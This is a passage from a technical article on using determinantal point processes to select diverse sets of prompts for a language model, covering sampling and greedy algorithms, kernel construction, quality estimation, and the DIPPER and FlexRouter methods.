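The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue represents what A and B have in common. The next is almost entirely C. The last represents the difference between A and B, and its eigenvalue is tiny because A and B hardly differ.

The sampler then picks k of these eigenvectors at random. The probability of picking a particular group is the product of its eigenvalues divided by e_k, the sum of such products over all groups of size k. This sum is an elementary symmetric polynomial. In the example, e_2 is 0.182, which is also the sum of the three determinants in the table of pairs. The sampler picks the first two eigenvectors 90.9% of the time, the first and third 6.9% of the time, and the second and third 2.3% of the time.

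Adding up e_k directly would again take billions of terms, but there is a shortcut. Write e_k^m for the sum that uses only the first m eigenvalues. A group of k eigenvalues either leaves out the m-th one or includes it along with k − 1 of the others, so

e_k^m = e_k^(m−1) + λ_m e_(k−1)^(m−1).

For 200 prompts and k = 5, computing all these sums takes about a thousand short steps. The sampler then goes through the eigenvectors from last to first. If r eigenvectors are still to be chosen when it reaches the m-th, it accepts the m-th with probability λ_m e_(r−1)^(m−1) / e_r^m. In the example, it accepts the third eigenvector with probability 9.1%, and if it rejects the third, it must accept the other two.

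The sampler then draws the prompts one at a time. The probability of drawing prompt i first is the average of the squared i-th entries of the k chosen eigenvectors. If the sampler has the first two eigenvectors, it draws C first with probability 50.0%, A with 25.4% and B with 24.6%. After each draw, it replaces its current vectors with one fewer, chosen to span the part of their space where the drawn prompt's entry is zero. The new vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The sampler computes new probabilities from them and repeats until no vectors are left.

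This projection makes near-copies unlikely to be selected together. If C is drawn first, the next draw is A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%. If A is drawn first, the next draw is almost certainly C, because removing A's direction also removes nearly all of B. The first two eigenvectors almost never produce the pair A and B. That pair comes almost entirely from the rare cases where the sampler has accepted the third eigenvector, the difference between A and B. Adding up all the ways to draw each pair gives exactly the k-DPP's probabilities of 6.7%, 47.4% and 45.9%.

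Finding the eigenvectors takes most of the time. The number of operations grows with n³, or about 8 million for 200 prompts, while drawing the prompts afterwards grows with nk³, or about 25,000 for k = 5. *Exact Sampling of Determinantal Point Processes without Eigendecomposition* (2018) reports that computing the eigenvectors generally took more than 90% of the running time in its experiments, and gives an exact sampler that avoids computing them. Someone drawing many sets from one kernel needs the eigenvectors only once, but a kernel that depends on the question needs new ones for every question. A pool of 200 is still far below the practical limit of around 10,000 items given in the *DPPy* documentation from max-div, a subset-selection tool, and the calculation takes minutes at that limit. For prompts, generating the answers will nearly always take much longer than choosing the set.

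### Building a set greedily

Instead of drawing a set, one can look for the set with the largest determinant. This problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. When choosing five prompts from a pool of 200, a computer could compute all 2.5 billion determinants if it had to do so only once. When choosing ten, there are about 2 × 10^16 sets, which is too many to search exhaustively.

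Greedy selection starts with the highest-quality prompt and repeatedly adds the one that multiplies the determinant by the largest factor. For prompt i, that factor is d_i², where d_i is the distance from its vector to the space spanned by the vectors of the prompts already in the set. Each step therefore adds the prompt with the largest d_i², and the main computation is updating these distances.

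Chen, Zhang and Zhou found a fast way to do it, based on the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a positive definite table as a triangular table times its own transpose. Each prompt i starts with d_i² = L_ii and an empty list c_i. After adding prompt j, the algorithm computes for every remaining prompt i

e_i = (L_ji − c_j · c_i) / d_j,

where the dot stands for the dot product of the two lists. It then appends e_i to the list c_i and subtracts e_i² from d_i². The list records how much of prompt i's vector lies in each direction that the set already covers, so the algorithm never has to compute a determinant from scratch.

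The starting values of d_i² for A, B and C are 0.36, 0.348 and 0.25, so the algorithm picks A first. For B, e = 0.3363 / 0.6 = 0.5605, and d² falls from 0.348 to 0.034. For C, e = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1, and d² falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. C now has the larger d², so the algorithm adds it, and the determinant becomes 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.0864, as in the table of pairs. Adding B in a third step would multiply the determinant by only 0.034.

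The running time grows with nk², so selecting five prompts from a pool of 200 takes a few thousand multiplications. In tests on 2,000 to 6,000 items, Chen, Zhang and Zhou report that their method was about 100 times faster than an earlier exact version of greedy selection and gave the same sets. On a laptop, it picked 20 films from several hundred candidates in less than two milliseconds in 99% of cases.

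Greedy selection has a much weaker guarantee here than for coverage. It is certain to reach only (1/k!)² of the largest possible determinant, where k! is the product of the numbers from 1 to k. That is 1/4 for two prompts and 1/14,400 for five. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, as coverage does, but the 63% guarantee also requires that adding an item never lowers the score. Adding a prompt with d_i² below 1 lowers the determinant, and every prompt has d_i² below 1 in a kernel with qualities like 0.60.

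Greedy selection can fall short even when choosing two prompts from three. For example, a general-purpose prompt might have quality 0.60 and a similarity of 0.7 to each of two specialised prompts, which have quality 0.55 and a similarity of 0 to each other. Greedy selection picks the general prompt first, then adds a specialised one, which gives a determinant of 0.056. The two specialised prompts together have a determinant of 0.092. In practice, greedy sets are usually much better than the guarantee, and *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* notes that researchers have often found them to be nearly optimal. But "optimal" here refers only to the determinant, and neither guarantee covers pass@k or the miss rate.

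### Drawing or maximising

The sampler and the greedy algorithm use the same kernel but serve different purposes. According to max-div's documentation, a DPP sampler returns a draw. A second run gives a different set, and the method does not indicate which is better. Keeping the last of ten draws is no better than drawing once, but one can draw many sets and keep the one with the largest determinant.

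Greedy selection returns the same set every time, except when candidates tie. Someone can read the five prompts, measure their combined false-positive rate on labelled cases, and know that the same five will run tomorrow. With a sampler, those measurements describe an average over many possible sets. Recording the random seed makes a single draw reproducible, but it doesn't show how the next draw will perform.

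Drawing a new set for each question doesn't raise average performance either. The expected pass@k is the average of the possible sets' pass@k, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the best set's. For A, B and C, the 2-DPP has an expected pass@2 of 0.877, while the greedy pair, A and C, has 0.890.

Drawing a new set each time protects against repeating one mistake forever. Suppose an auditor checks a model every week with two of these three prompts, and one kind of unsafe behavior shows up only under B. An auditor who always uses the greedy pair will never find it, because that pair leaves out B. The 2-DPP includes B in 52.6% of its draws, so after five weeks there is a 97.6% chance that at least one audit has used B. Drawing also helps whenever the kernel is wrong about which prompts fail together, because a fixed set repeats the error each time and a new draw may not.

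Sampling can draw mostly weak prompts when most of the pool is mediocre. Suppose that 20 prompts out of 200 have quality 0.6, the other 180 have quality 0.4, and no two are similar. Greedy selection takes five of the good ones. The 5-DPP weights each prompt by its squared quality, so a good prompt gets 2.25 times the weight of a weak one. But the weak ones outnumber the good ones nine to one, so on average about four of the five drawn prompts are weak. Raising θ or removing the worst prompts beforehand would correct this. The problem doesn't arise in a pool as small as A, B and C.

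### Limits that come from the mathematics

The determinant depends on the whole set, but the kernel contains only information about single prompts and pairs. In the earlier example with four types of question, the two sets of three prompts had the same single-prompt and pairwise values but different pass@3. If the similarities come from the pairwise overlaps, both sets have the same L_S and therefore the same determinant, so a DPP can't score the better set higher, however accurate the kernel is.

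A DPP also cannot select the same prompt twice. Two copies of A have identical vectors, so any set that contains both has a volume of zero. But using A twice works better than pairing it with B or W. When a pool contains one strong prompt and no good prompt to pair with it, repeating the strong prompt may be the best use of the budget.

The set also can't have more members than the rank of the kernel, which is the number of independent directions among its vectors, because any larger set has a determinant of zero. Suppose each prompt's vector contains just two numbers, its success rates on counting and age puzzles. The vectors for A, B and C then lie in a plane and enclose no volume, so a 3-DPP is undefined because its denominator is zero. Chen, Zhang and Zhou prove that their greedy algorithm has the same limit, since every remaining d_i² is zero once the set has as many members as the rank.

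A budget of five is unlikely to reach this ceiling when the vectors are text embeddings with hundreds of entries, but a larger budget can. Zou and Marzouk describe each arrangement of atoms with 1,160 numbers and compare arrangements using the cosines of those vectors. In exact arithmetic, a determinantal point process with this kernel cannot select more than 1,160 members, yet they report results for sets of up to 6,400 and do not explain how they drew those sets.

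Near-copies cause problems well before the determinant reaches zero. Suppose a pool contains three paraphrases of the same prompt, with pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. If their qualities are equal, the 2-DPP draws these pairs with probabilities of 55%, 33% and 11%. A difference of 0.04 in similarity, which may be only noise in the embeddings, makes the first pair about five times as likely as the last. An increase from 0.20 to 0.24 would change a pair's determinant by less than 2%. The greedy algorithm has a related numerical problem, because it divides by d_j and a value close to zero magnifies rounding errors. Chen, Zhang and Zhou therefore stop the algorithm when d_j² falls below a small threshold.

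The logarithm of the determinant falls towards minus infinity as the determinant approaches zero. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found that this made their training so unstable that only a carefully chosen weight on diversity worked. They fixed the problem by adding the identity matrix to the kernel. For k vectors of length 1, log det(L_S + I) always lies between 0 and k. Adding the identity also gives the kernel full rank, which removes the limit on set size. Because adding a prompt can no longer lower log det(L_S + I), greedy selection regains its 63% guarantee when the goal is to maximise that quantity.

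However, adding the identity matrix weakens repulsion. It increases the diagonal entries of the kernel and leaves the entries for pairs unchanged, which is equivalent to giving each prompt a direction that it shares with no other. With vectors of length 1, adding the whole identity matrix halves the similarity between every pair of prompts, so two identical prompts count as having a similarity of 0.5. Their determinant is then three-quarters of that for two unrelated prompts, and a sampler would draw both copies quite often.

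The effect is stronger when qualities are below 1, because the addition is then large compared with the original diagonal. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the kernel changes the 2-DPP probabilities for A, B and C as follows.

| Multiple added | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 47.4% | 45.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 45.9% | 44.5% |
| 0.1 | 23.0% | 39.0% | 38.0% |
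| 1 | 33.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |

Adding the whole identity matrix makes the choice almost uniform, and A with B becomes the most likely pair. Adding a hundredth of it nearly preserves the preference for C and still keeps every determinant away from zero. The amount added must therefore be small compared with the squared qualities, which here are between 0.25 and 0.36.

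## Building the kernel from prompts and questions

For a pool of 200 prompts, the kernel L_ij = q_i s_ij q_j needs 200 quality scores and 19,900 pairwise similarities, all available before the model answers. The similarities usually come from comparing vectors, so the main decision is what to turn into a vector. There are four obvious candidates.

| Source of the vectors | Two prompts count as similar if | Work for each new question | Similarities change with the question |
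|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | the instructions mean much the same | none | no |
| Prompt and question, embedded together | the combined texts mean much the same | n passes of an embedding model | yes |
| The model's activations on the pair | the model processes the two pairs in much the same way | n passes of the model itself | yes |
| Success record | they solve the same development questions | none | no |

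Even with fixed similarities, the selected set can change with the question if the qualities do.

### Prompt texts and success records

Embedding the prompt's text takes the least computation of the options. Hu and colleagues' system, DIPPER, embeds each prompt once with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This works even when the answering model is available only through a company's API. The similarity matrix for five varied prompts from their pool has a log-determinant of −1.24, the same as if every pair had a similarity of about 0.43. Unrelated prompts would have a log-determinant of 0.

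A prompt's text vector can't capture how the prompt works on a particular question. "Work backwards" and "check small cases" mean different things, but on the stairs question both lead to the rule of adding the previous two counts. On a question about retracing a journey, only "work backwards" is much use. The similarity between the two prompts' text vectors is the same for both questions, and it may also reflect wording more than method.

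The choice of embedding model also matters for some tasks. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduces PoolDPP, which uses a k-DPP to select a language model's responses rather than its prompts. On open-ended text, MiniLM and the larger Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gave very similar trade-offs between quality and diversity. On mathematics problems, the larger model distinguished more clearly than MiniLM between solutions with different structures.

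A success record is one row of the success table, with an entry for each development question. Correlations between rows estimate failure overlap directly, but chance in individual answers also affects the rows. Suppose the pool contains two copies of prompt A, which solves counting puzzles with probability 0.9 and age puzzles with probability 0.3. If each copy answers every development question once, the correlation between their rows is only about 0.375, however many questions there are. Five answers per question would raise it to 0.75 but take five times as much compute.

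With one answer per question, the correlation between A and C, which is good at age puzzles, is −0.367. The determinant ignores the sign of the correlation s, so the factor 1 − s² is 0.86 for A and its copy and 0.87 for A and C. A DPP would therefore hardly distinguish A's worst partner, the copy, from its best, C. Chen, Zhang and Zhou suggested replacing s with (1 + s)/2, which changes the factors to 0.53 and 0.90. This step matters much more for success records than for text embeddings, because embeddings rarely point in opposite directions.

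There is some evidence that behaviour carries information that meaning does not. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models using a measure of how well their outputs compress together. On all ten families of benchmarks, failures were less correlated in pairs that differed more on this measure, after controlling for the models' capability and the semantic similarity of their outputs. It is an open question whether the same is true of two prompts given to one model.

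### Why joint vectors need centring

A prompt-question representation is a vector that a model computes from a prompt and a question together. In principle, these vectors can show that two prompts are equivalent on one question but not on another. *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing in-context examples, which are solved questions that the model reads before the new one. A fixed subset may not suit unseen questions, but a full search for each question takes too long. A kernel built from prompt-question vectors is a possible compromise because it changes with the question and needs no trial answers.

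No published study appears to have drawn instruction prompts from a DPP over prompt-question representations, so the evidence on how to build the kernel comes from work on other kinds of vectors and from the geometry.

All 200 combined texts contain the same question, which is often longer than the prompt. This is a problem because their vectors then have a large part in common, so every cosine is close to 1. For the stairs question, for example, suppose the vectors have three entries and their mean over the pool is (50, 1, 1).

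| Prompt | Joint vector | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Work backwards | (50, 4, 2) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Start from the last step | (50, 4, 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Write equations first | (50, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |

The first two prompts are paraphrases, and their joint vectors have a cosine of 0.9998. The cosine for "work backwards" and "write equations first" is almost as high, at 0.997. Mean-centring (subtracting the mean) lowers the cosines to 0.95 and 0.32 respectively.

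In exact arithmetic, a k-DPP can still separate these prompts without centring, because it uses only the ratios between determinants. But all the useful information is in the third and fourth decimal places, where any small disturbance can obscure it. The table shows the probabilities when a 2-DPP chooses among these three prompts with equal qualities, before and after adding 0.01 times the identity matrix to the kernel.

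| Pair | Joint | Centred | Joint, 0.01 added | Centred, 0.01 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards, last step | 3.1% | 5.0% | 28.1% | 5.8% |
| Backwards, equations | 40.6% | 45.0% | 34.6% | 44.7% |
| Last step, equations | 56.3% | 50.0% | 37.3% | 49.5% |

With the joint vectors, the small addition makes the choice close to random, and noise in the embeddings would have a similar effect. After greedy selection picks "work backwards", every other prompt has a d² below 0.01, so a stopping threshold meant for numerical errors could end the search.

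The mean has to be over prompts for the same question. A single mean over all questions would leave the question-specific part in each vector, which causes the problem.

Several studies of other embeddings support centring. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors share a dominant mean direction that reflects word frequency more than meaning, and that removing it and a few other shared directions improved results on later tasks. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that such vectors spread almost evenly in all directions around their centre, so they crowd together mainly because of a common shift. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), which classifies rows of tables, subtracting the average embedding improved accuracy on every dataset. None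 of these studies used pairs that share a question, whose embeddings should have an even larger common part.

Even after centring, the selected set may not change with the question, because each vector still contains whatever the prompt contributes regardless of the question. If that part dominates, the similarities will be nearly the same for every question, and the joint vectors will add little to what text vectors provide with less computation. One check is to also subtract each prompt's average over many questions and see how much remains.

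The vectors also need to have length 1, because otherwise a longer vector will count as higher quality, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* warns. This scaling has to come after centring, because subtracting the mean changes the lengths. If a prompt's vector lies close to the mean, what remains after centring may be mostly noise, and scaling it to length 1 gives that noise the same weight as a real difference.

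### Using the model's own activations

An embedding model may group prompts differently from the model that will answer. Another option is to run the answering model on each prompt with the question and record its activations. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates that vector at each layer, so this option requires choosing a layer and a way to combine the token vectors.

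The order of the prompt and question matters because, in most language models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. If the question comes first, its tokens have identical vectors under all 200 prompts, and including them in the average only adds to the part that the averaged vectors share. If the prompt comes first, it can affect the vector of every token in the question, so averaging over those tokens represents how the model processes the question under that prompt.

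Using only the final position can make unrelated texts look nearly identical. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared vectors for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, in Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999. For the same sentences, averages of the model's token outputs had an average cosine of 0.453. A failure with one readout is therefore little evidence that the model's activations aren't useful.

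There is less evidence about which layer to use. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes a 2019 study of earlier models, which found that higher layers give vectors that depend more on context. This is a reason to prefer higher layers for prompt-question pairs. PoolDPP's developers tried averaging the last-layer vectors of the model that wrote the responses. These averages did about as well as the small embedding model in several settings but did not consistently improve on it. The developers did not search thoroughly over layers and ways of averaging.

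The most encouraging results come from RepExp, the filter that Tuyls and colleagues use to select responses. It averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens, shortens the result to 512 numbers with a random projection, and subtracts the mean over responses to the same question. It picks the first response at random. After that, it always picks the response whose vector h has the largest value of

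hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the responses already picked.

This value is large when h points in a direction that the earlier picks have barely covered. The rule is closely related to a DPP, because

det(Σ + hhᵀ) = det(Σ) (1 + hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

so the response with the largest value is also the one that increases the determinant most. Tuyls and colleagues set λ to 1. Apart from the random start, RepExp is therefore greedy selection for log det(L_S + I), where L holds the dot products of the centred vectors. It has no separate measure of quality, so its results are a fairly direct test of the features.

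For most questions, the pool held 6,400 responses. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random selection by more than 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, measured by the average number of responses to check before finding a correct one. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last or second-to-last token. The gains were largest on hard questions and grew with model strength. The weakest models, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gained nothing or got worse. RepExp didn't help with responses generated at a high temperature either, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text has unusual vectors without being more likely to be correct.

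RepExp's vectors come from finished responses, which already contain the correct or incorrect reasoning, while a prompt-question vector comes from the model before it has written anything. RepExp shows that activations can distinguish answers that differ in useful ways, but not that they can predict which prompts will lead to different answers.

### The cost of reading every pair

If a question has 100 tokens and each prompt has 30, reading all 200 pairs means processing 26,000 tokens per question. Five answers of 512 tokens, the maximum length in Hu and colleagues' experiments, total 2,560 tokens. Each token takes roughly the same arithmetic whether the model reads or writes it, so choosing the prompts could take ten times as much computation as answering. It would take less than ten times as long, because the model can process many tokens at once when reading. But someone who cares only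 about pass@k might do better to use the computation to generate more answers.

Several changes can reduce the computation. If the question comes first, the model can process it once, keep the intermediate results, and then read only the 200 prompts, for a total of 6,100 tokens. However, the prompt then can't affect how the model processes the question's tokens, so this order provides less information. Filtering by quality could reduce the pool from 200 prompts to 40 before the model reads any of them with the question. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters would need less than a tenth of the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same text. The computation for reading the pairs also matters less when answers are long, since five answers of 8,192 tokens come to about 41,000 tokens, more than all the pairs contain.

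Once the vectors of 512 numbers exist, computing the 19,900 similarities takes only about 10 million multiplications. For large pools, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* uses a shortcut called the dual kernel, which replaces the n × n table with a D × D table, where D is the number of entries in each vector. The two tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and for fixed D the sampler's computation grows in proportion to n instead of n³. With 200 prompts and 512 entries, the original table is smaller, so the shortcut has no advantage.

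### Estimating quality

The simplest estimate of a prompt's quality is its accuracy on development questions. But prompts from a good pool may differ very little in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues measured their 200 prompts on a larger sample of MATH questions with the model Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, the accuracies ranged from roughly 46% to 56%. On 20 development questions, that range amounts to a difference of two correct answers. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of two percentage points and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of eight points, only about 6% of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between prompts.

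The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the pool's average by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are. With figures like these, shrinkage would make all the prompts almost equal in quality, so the choice would depend largely on their similarities. When there are no development questions, Hu and colleagues suggest giving every prompt the same score or using knowledge of the subject.

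An average also hides that different prompts suit different questions. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (2023) distinguishes finding the prompt that does best on average from finding the best prompt for each question. *Automatic Prompt Selection for Large Language Models* (2024) trains an evaluator to score a prompt together with a question and its context, then ranks a fixed pool of prompts by this score. *QPO* (2024), which writes a new prompt for each question, also learns from scores of individual question–prompt pairs. Its results changed little when it started without expert-written prompts, because even a pool of ordinary prompts contains some that work well for a given question.

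Such a score can go straight into the kernel as q_i. The kernel in *PromptRefine* (2024), which selects in-context examples, has this form:

L_ij = r_i s_ij r_j,

where r_i is the similarity between example i and the new question, and s_ij is the similarity between the two examples. The qualities change with the question while the similarities stay fixed. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) trains a DPP for the same task. For instructions, however, similarity to the question would be a poor measure of quality. A solved puzzle about stairs resembles a new one, but "work backwards" doesn't resemble either of them, however much it helps.

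Question-dependent quality could improve pass@2 on the puzzles. Suppose a predictor recognises the type of puzzle and gives A, B and C their true success probabilities for that type, while the similarities stay at 0.95 for A with B and 0.2 for the other pairs. Greedy selection takes A and B for counting puzzles, which gives a pass@2 of 0.988. It takes C and either A or B for age puzzles, which gives 0.86. The average is 0.924, compared with 0.89 for using A and C on every puzzle.

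If the predictor gave each prompt's exact probability of success on a question, the best set would be the k prompts with the highest probabilities, because separate answers to one question are independent. Diversity helps because these probabilities are uncertain. If the predictor misjudges a question, it is likely to be wrong about similar prompts together, and including a different prompt guards against that. A question-dependent kernel should therefore treat two prompts as similar when the predictor's errors for them tend to coincide, which isn't quite the same as having similar text or activations. The more accurate the predictor is, the more weight the kernel should give to quality.

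### DIPPER's selector

DIPPER combines text similarity with accuracy on development questions. Its candidates are reasoning instructions, which Hu and colleagues also call role prompts. For each prompt i, the selector has a fidelity score u_i, the prompt's accuracy on the development questions, and an embedding of the prompt's text with length 1. If R is the table whose rows are the embeddings of the prompts in a set, then RRᵀ is the table of their similarities. Hu and colleagues define the semantic volume as

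V = log det(RRᵀ),

which is the logarithm of the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span.

To include accuracy, DIPPER multiplies row i of R by exp(αu_i/2), where α sets the weight of accuracy. Each similarity s_ij then becomes

exp(αu_i/2) s_ij exp(αu_j/2),

which is the kernel formula with q_i = exp(αu_i/2). Multiplying a row or a column by a number multiplies the determinant by the same number, so each prompt contributes its squared quality, exp(αu_i). The determinant is therefore

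exp(α ∑u_i) × det(RRᵀ),

and its logarithm is

V + α ∑u_i.

If u_i itself were the quality, a prompt that happened to fail all 20 development questions would have a quality of zero, and no set containing it could be selected. The exponential gives such a prompt a quality of 1, so it can still be selected.

DIPPER's α plays the same role as θ in Chen, Zhang and Zhou's formula and corresponds to θ / (1 − θ). At α = 0, the set may include prompts that are unusual because they are useless. For example, the pair A and W ties with the pair A and C because their similarities are equal. Any positive α up to about 25 selects A and C, and a larger α selects the top-scoring pair, A and B.

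A large α also magnifies the effect of luck. One extra correct answer out of 20 raises u_i by 0.05 and multiplies the determinant by exp(0.05α). This factor is 2.7 at α = 20 and 148 at α = 100, enough to cancel the penalty for a similarity of about 0.8 and 0.997, respectively.

Hu and colleagues compared how the combined score ranks sets of prompts with the sets' accuracy on MATH. The rank correlation rose as α increased from zero, reached about 0.8 for some values, and then fell. DIPPER's accuracy gains fit this pattern. However, the test measured accuracy after combining the answers, so the best α for pass@k could be different.

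DIPPER doesn't sample prompt sets. It builds one set by greedy selection on the combined score, starting with the most accurate prompt. Hu and colleagues cite the guarantee for greedy selection, which requires that adding a prompt never lowers the score. Adding prompt i changes the score by αu_i + log d_i², where d_i is computed from the unscaled embeddings. This change can be negative when α is small, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

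Hu and colleagues test a sampling variant called Random+, which draws prompts with probabilities proportional to their accuracy and ignores similarity. A later paper, *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), uses the name DIPPER for a similar method in its comparison. Each attempt independently draws one of seven fixed prompts, with probabilities that depend on accuracy, so the same prompt can come up more than once. The paper's results for "DIPPER" therefore do not test selection by volume.

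One could draw sets from a k-DPP with DIPPER's kernel, but probably not with the same α. PoolDPP uses one kernel both for drawing sets and for greedy selection. It sets a response's squared quality to its probability raised to the power 1/T, so a smaller T gives quality more weight, as a larger α does. Its experiments used T from 0.43 to 1.22 for drawing and from 1 to 500 for greedy selection. A random draw already spreads its choices over the pool and benefits from a strong preference for quality, while greedy selection with the same preference would pick near-copies of the best response.

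## Training the kernel on which prompts succeed

An embedding model is trained to compare meanings, not to identify which prompts fail together. A DPP with a kernel built from embeddings may therefore increase diversity without much benefit. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports that PoolDPP improved only diversity, whether or not the embedding model received an instruction describing the task. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used a k-DPP with a fixed kernel to choose reference questions, and the gain over random choice was small. The alternative is to train the kernel on a success table, so that prompts count as similar when they fail on the same questions.

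### Why likelihood training does not fit

DPPs are usually trained by maximum likelihood. Each training input comes with one observed set, and training adjusts the kernel to make that set more probable. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, did this for news summaries, where the input is a group of articles and the observed set is the sentences of a good summary. They kept the similarities fixed and learned only the weights θ in the quality q_i = exp(½ θ · f_i), where f_i is a list of features of sentence i. The log-likelihood is then concave in θ, so any local maximum an optimiser finds is also a global maximum. Gillenwater, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Expectation-Maximization for Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, note that this guarantee no longer holds when learning the whole kernel, which is conjectured to be NP-hard.

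A success table records which prompts solve each question, but it has no observed sets to use as training targets. If 20 of 200 prompts solve a question, about a billion of the 2.5 billion possible sets of five contain at least one of them. All of these sets are equally good for that question, so choosing one as the target would be arbitrary. Using all the successful prompts as the target would be worse, because training would make the DPP treat near-copies as different. Prompts A and B are near-copies that usually both solve counting puzzles, so they would often be in the target together, and training would raise the likelihood of that target by lowering their similarity.

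One could instead train a predictor to score each candidate separately, but that would again mean selecting the top scorers. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (2026), which selects among a model's lines of reasoning, includes such a predictor as a baseline. In one test, the predictor's first choice was correct 71.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a random choice. But its pass@16 was 93.8%, below the 95.2% for random selection.

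### The coverage loss

For training, it is enough to know how often the DPP would draw a set that fails. Let F be the set of prompts that fail on a question. A draw misses if all its members are in F. The denominator det(L + I) is the sum of det(L_S) over all possible sets, and the same identity applied to F alone gives det(L_F + I) for the sets inside F. So

P(miss) = det(L_F + I) / det(L + I).

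Computing P(miss), the probability of drawing no successful prompt, takes only two determinants, no matter how many sets contain a successful prompt. A natural loss for each question is −log(1 − P(miss)), which falls as the chance of drawing at least one successful prompt rises.

Suppose A and B fail on an age puzzle and C solves it. With the kernel used earlier for these three prompts, the two determinants are 1.720 and 2.143, so the DPP misses C with probability 0.80. Almost all of these misses are draws of one prompt or none. Multiplying the kernel by 19 raises the average draw to two prompts and lowers the miss probability to 0.18, without changing which prompts count as similar. Training could therefore reduce this loss mostly by making the DPP draw larger sets.

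With a fixed budget, only sets of exactly k prompts count. Their determinants add up to e_k(L), the elementary symmetric polynomial that the sampler also uses, so

P_k(miss) = e_k(L_F) / e_k(L).

For k = 2, this is 0.0122 / 0.1822, or 6.7%. Multiplying the kernel by a constant no longer changes the result. The recursion used for sampling computes both sums quickly. *Learning k-Determinantal Point Processes for Personalized Ranking* (2024) uses e_k in a training loss for recommendations, but its observed sets come from users' past choices.

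Differentiating the formula shows that a small percentage increase in q_i changes P_k(miss) by that percentage multiplied by 2 × (the share of missing draws that contain i − the share of all draws that contain i). In the example, raising C's quality by 1% lowers the miss probability by about 1.9% of its value, while raising either A's or B's by 1% increases it by about 0.9%. Raising the similarity of A and B from 0.95 to 0.97 also lowers the miss probability, from 6.7% to 4.2%. Training on this loss would therefore make the vectors of prompts more similar when those prompts fail together on questions that other prompts solve.

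The formula extends to prompts that don't always give the same result on a question. If prompt i fails with probability f_i, replace L_F with the table whose entries are √f_i L_ij √f_j. This multiplies each set's determinant by the product of its members' failure probabilities, which is the chance that they all fail. For A, B and C, the miss probability is 8.3% on counting puzzles and 16.3% on age puzzles. The average is 12.3%, which matches the 2-DPP's expected pass@2 of 0.877.

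For a safety judge, F would contain the instructions with which the judge misses a harmful output. The loss would then need a second term for false alarms.

### FlexRouter

*FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a DPP with the unrestricted form of this loss, but uses it to choose language models rather than prompts. For each question, it selects up to ten models from a pool of thousands, and the question counts as solved if at least one of them answers correctly. The training data come from RouterEval, a benchmark that records whether each model answered each question correctly.

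A text encoder, RoBERTa-base, turns the question into a vector v of 128 numbers, and each model i has a learned vector u_i of the same length. The quality of model i is σ(v · u_i), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two models is the cosine of their vectors. Only quality depends on the question. Wei and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, binary cross-entropy, to the coverage loss to penalise quality scores that poorly predict whether each model succeeds. At test time, greedy selection builds the set.

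The table compares FlexRouter with two trained routers by the percentage of questions solved, averaged over five tasks for the smaller pool and six for the larger. EmbedLLM predicts each model's success separately and picks the k models most likely to succeed. BaRP learns a selection policy from the rewards of its past choices.

| Pool | k | FlexRouter | EmbedLLM | BaRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,811 models | 1 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 52.7 |
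| 3,811 models | 3 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| 3,811 models | 10 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| 5,000 models | 1 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| 5,000 models | 2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 82.2 |
| 5,000 models | 10 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 |

FlexRouter is clearly worse when it may choose only one model and better when it may choose ten. In the smaller pool, its sets of ten contained 4.9 correct models on average, against 5.2 for EmbedLLM's, but fewer of its sets had no correct model at all. The coverage loss should produce this trade-off.

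The size of the advantage is less certain. For the smaller pool, Wei and colleagues report averages of 86.3%, 87.2% and 88.4% for FlexRouter in different runs, so the variation between runs is not much smaller than the lead over EmbedLLM. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, FlexRouter beats BaRP by one question out of 238, though they write that it substantially outperforms both baselines. Several of the tasks are multiple choice, and WinoGrande offers only two answers, so any set in which two models disagree on a WinoGrande question must contain the correct one.

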